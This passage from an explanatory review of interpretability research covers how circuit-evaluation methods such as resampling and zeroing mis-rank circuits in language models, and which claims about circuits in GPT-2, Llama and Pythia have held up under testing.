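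The error rate depended heavily on the choice of replacement. For circuits that complete a range of years with a later year, resampling ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 4.4% of pairs, while zeroing did so in 53.4%. In the pairs that zeroing got wrong, the circuit it ranked higher did about 26 percentage points worse on the new prompts. This comparison somewhat favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling for the final test. Resampling was also unreliable among circuits found by four automated methods, where it ranked the worse one higher in 13 to 24% of pairs.

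Geng and colleagues also used ten networks built to contain a known circuit, which can serve for calibration as a known signal does in physics. The built-in circuits gave the full network's answers on 97 to 100% of new prompts. In one network, zeroing ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between the built-in circuit and an altered one, and the average loss on new prompts was 61 points. Since the built-in circuit was nearly perfect, zeroing must have ranked an altered circuit above the correct one in most of these errors.

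The replacements seem to cause some of these errors by changing the circuit's inputs. Geng and colleagues selected 100 cases where the ranking was wrong and restored some of the full model's normal activations. The ranking reversed in 96 of them.

### Which claims have passed

Claims that a circuit can reproduce a narrow behaviour on its own have held up fairly well in tests. The published GPT-2 circuit for the task with Mary and John gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of Geng and colleagues' new prompts. But Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs, so the result applies only to prompts like those tested.

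There is also good evidence for task-specific circuits in larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested circuits from Llama-8B on tasks other than the ones they came from. An arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic but only 0.04 on the name task. The name-task circuit scored 1.06 on its own task and 0.15 on arithmetic. A circuit that just kept the model working in general should have scored well on both.

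But a circuit of the same size, found from an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on names. If a researcher had thought the mixture was a single task, this circuit would have seemed to confirm it. A high score shows that the selected connections are enough for the examples, but the examples may still depend on two separate mechanisms.

A claim that a direction carries a particular signal can also be credible if evidence beyond the change in output supports it. Makelov and colleagues calculated, without training a patch, which direction in GPT-2's residual stream would most affect the heads that copy a name. Its cosine similarity to the direction DAS had found was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The earlier heads that signal the name's position also wrote to the DAS direction. The evidence therefore covers how the signal enters the residual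 stream, how later heads read it, and how changing it affects the output.

Claims that a circuit is the only one for a behaviour have not passed testing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence against such claims by searching repeatedly for circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, even though nobody can list all the alternative circuits in these models.
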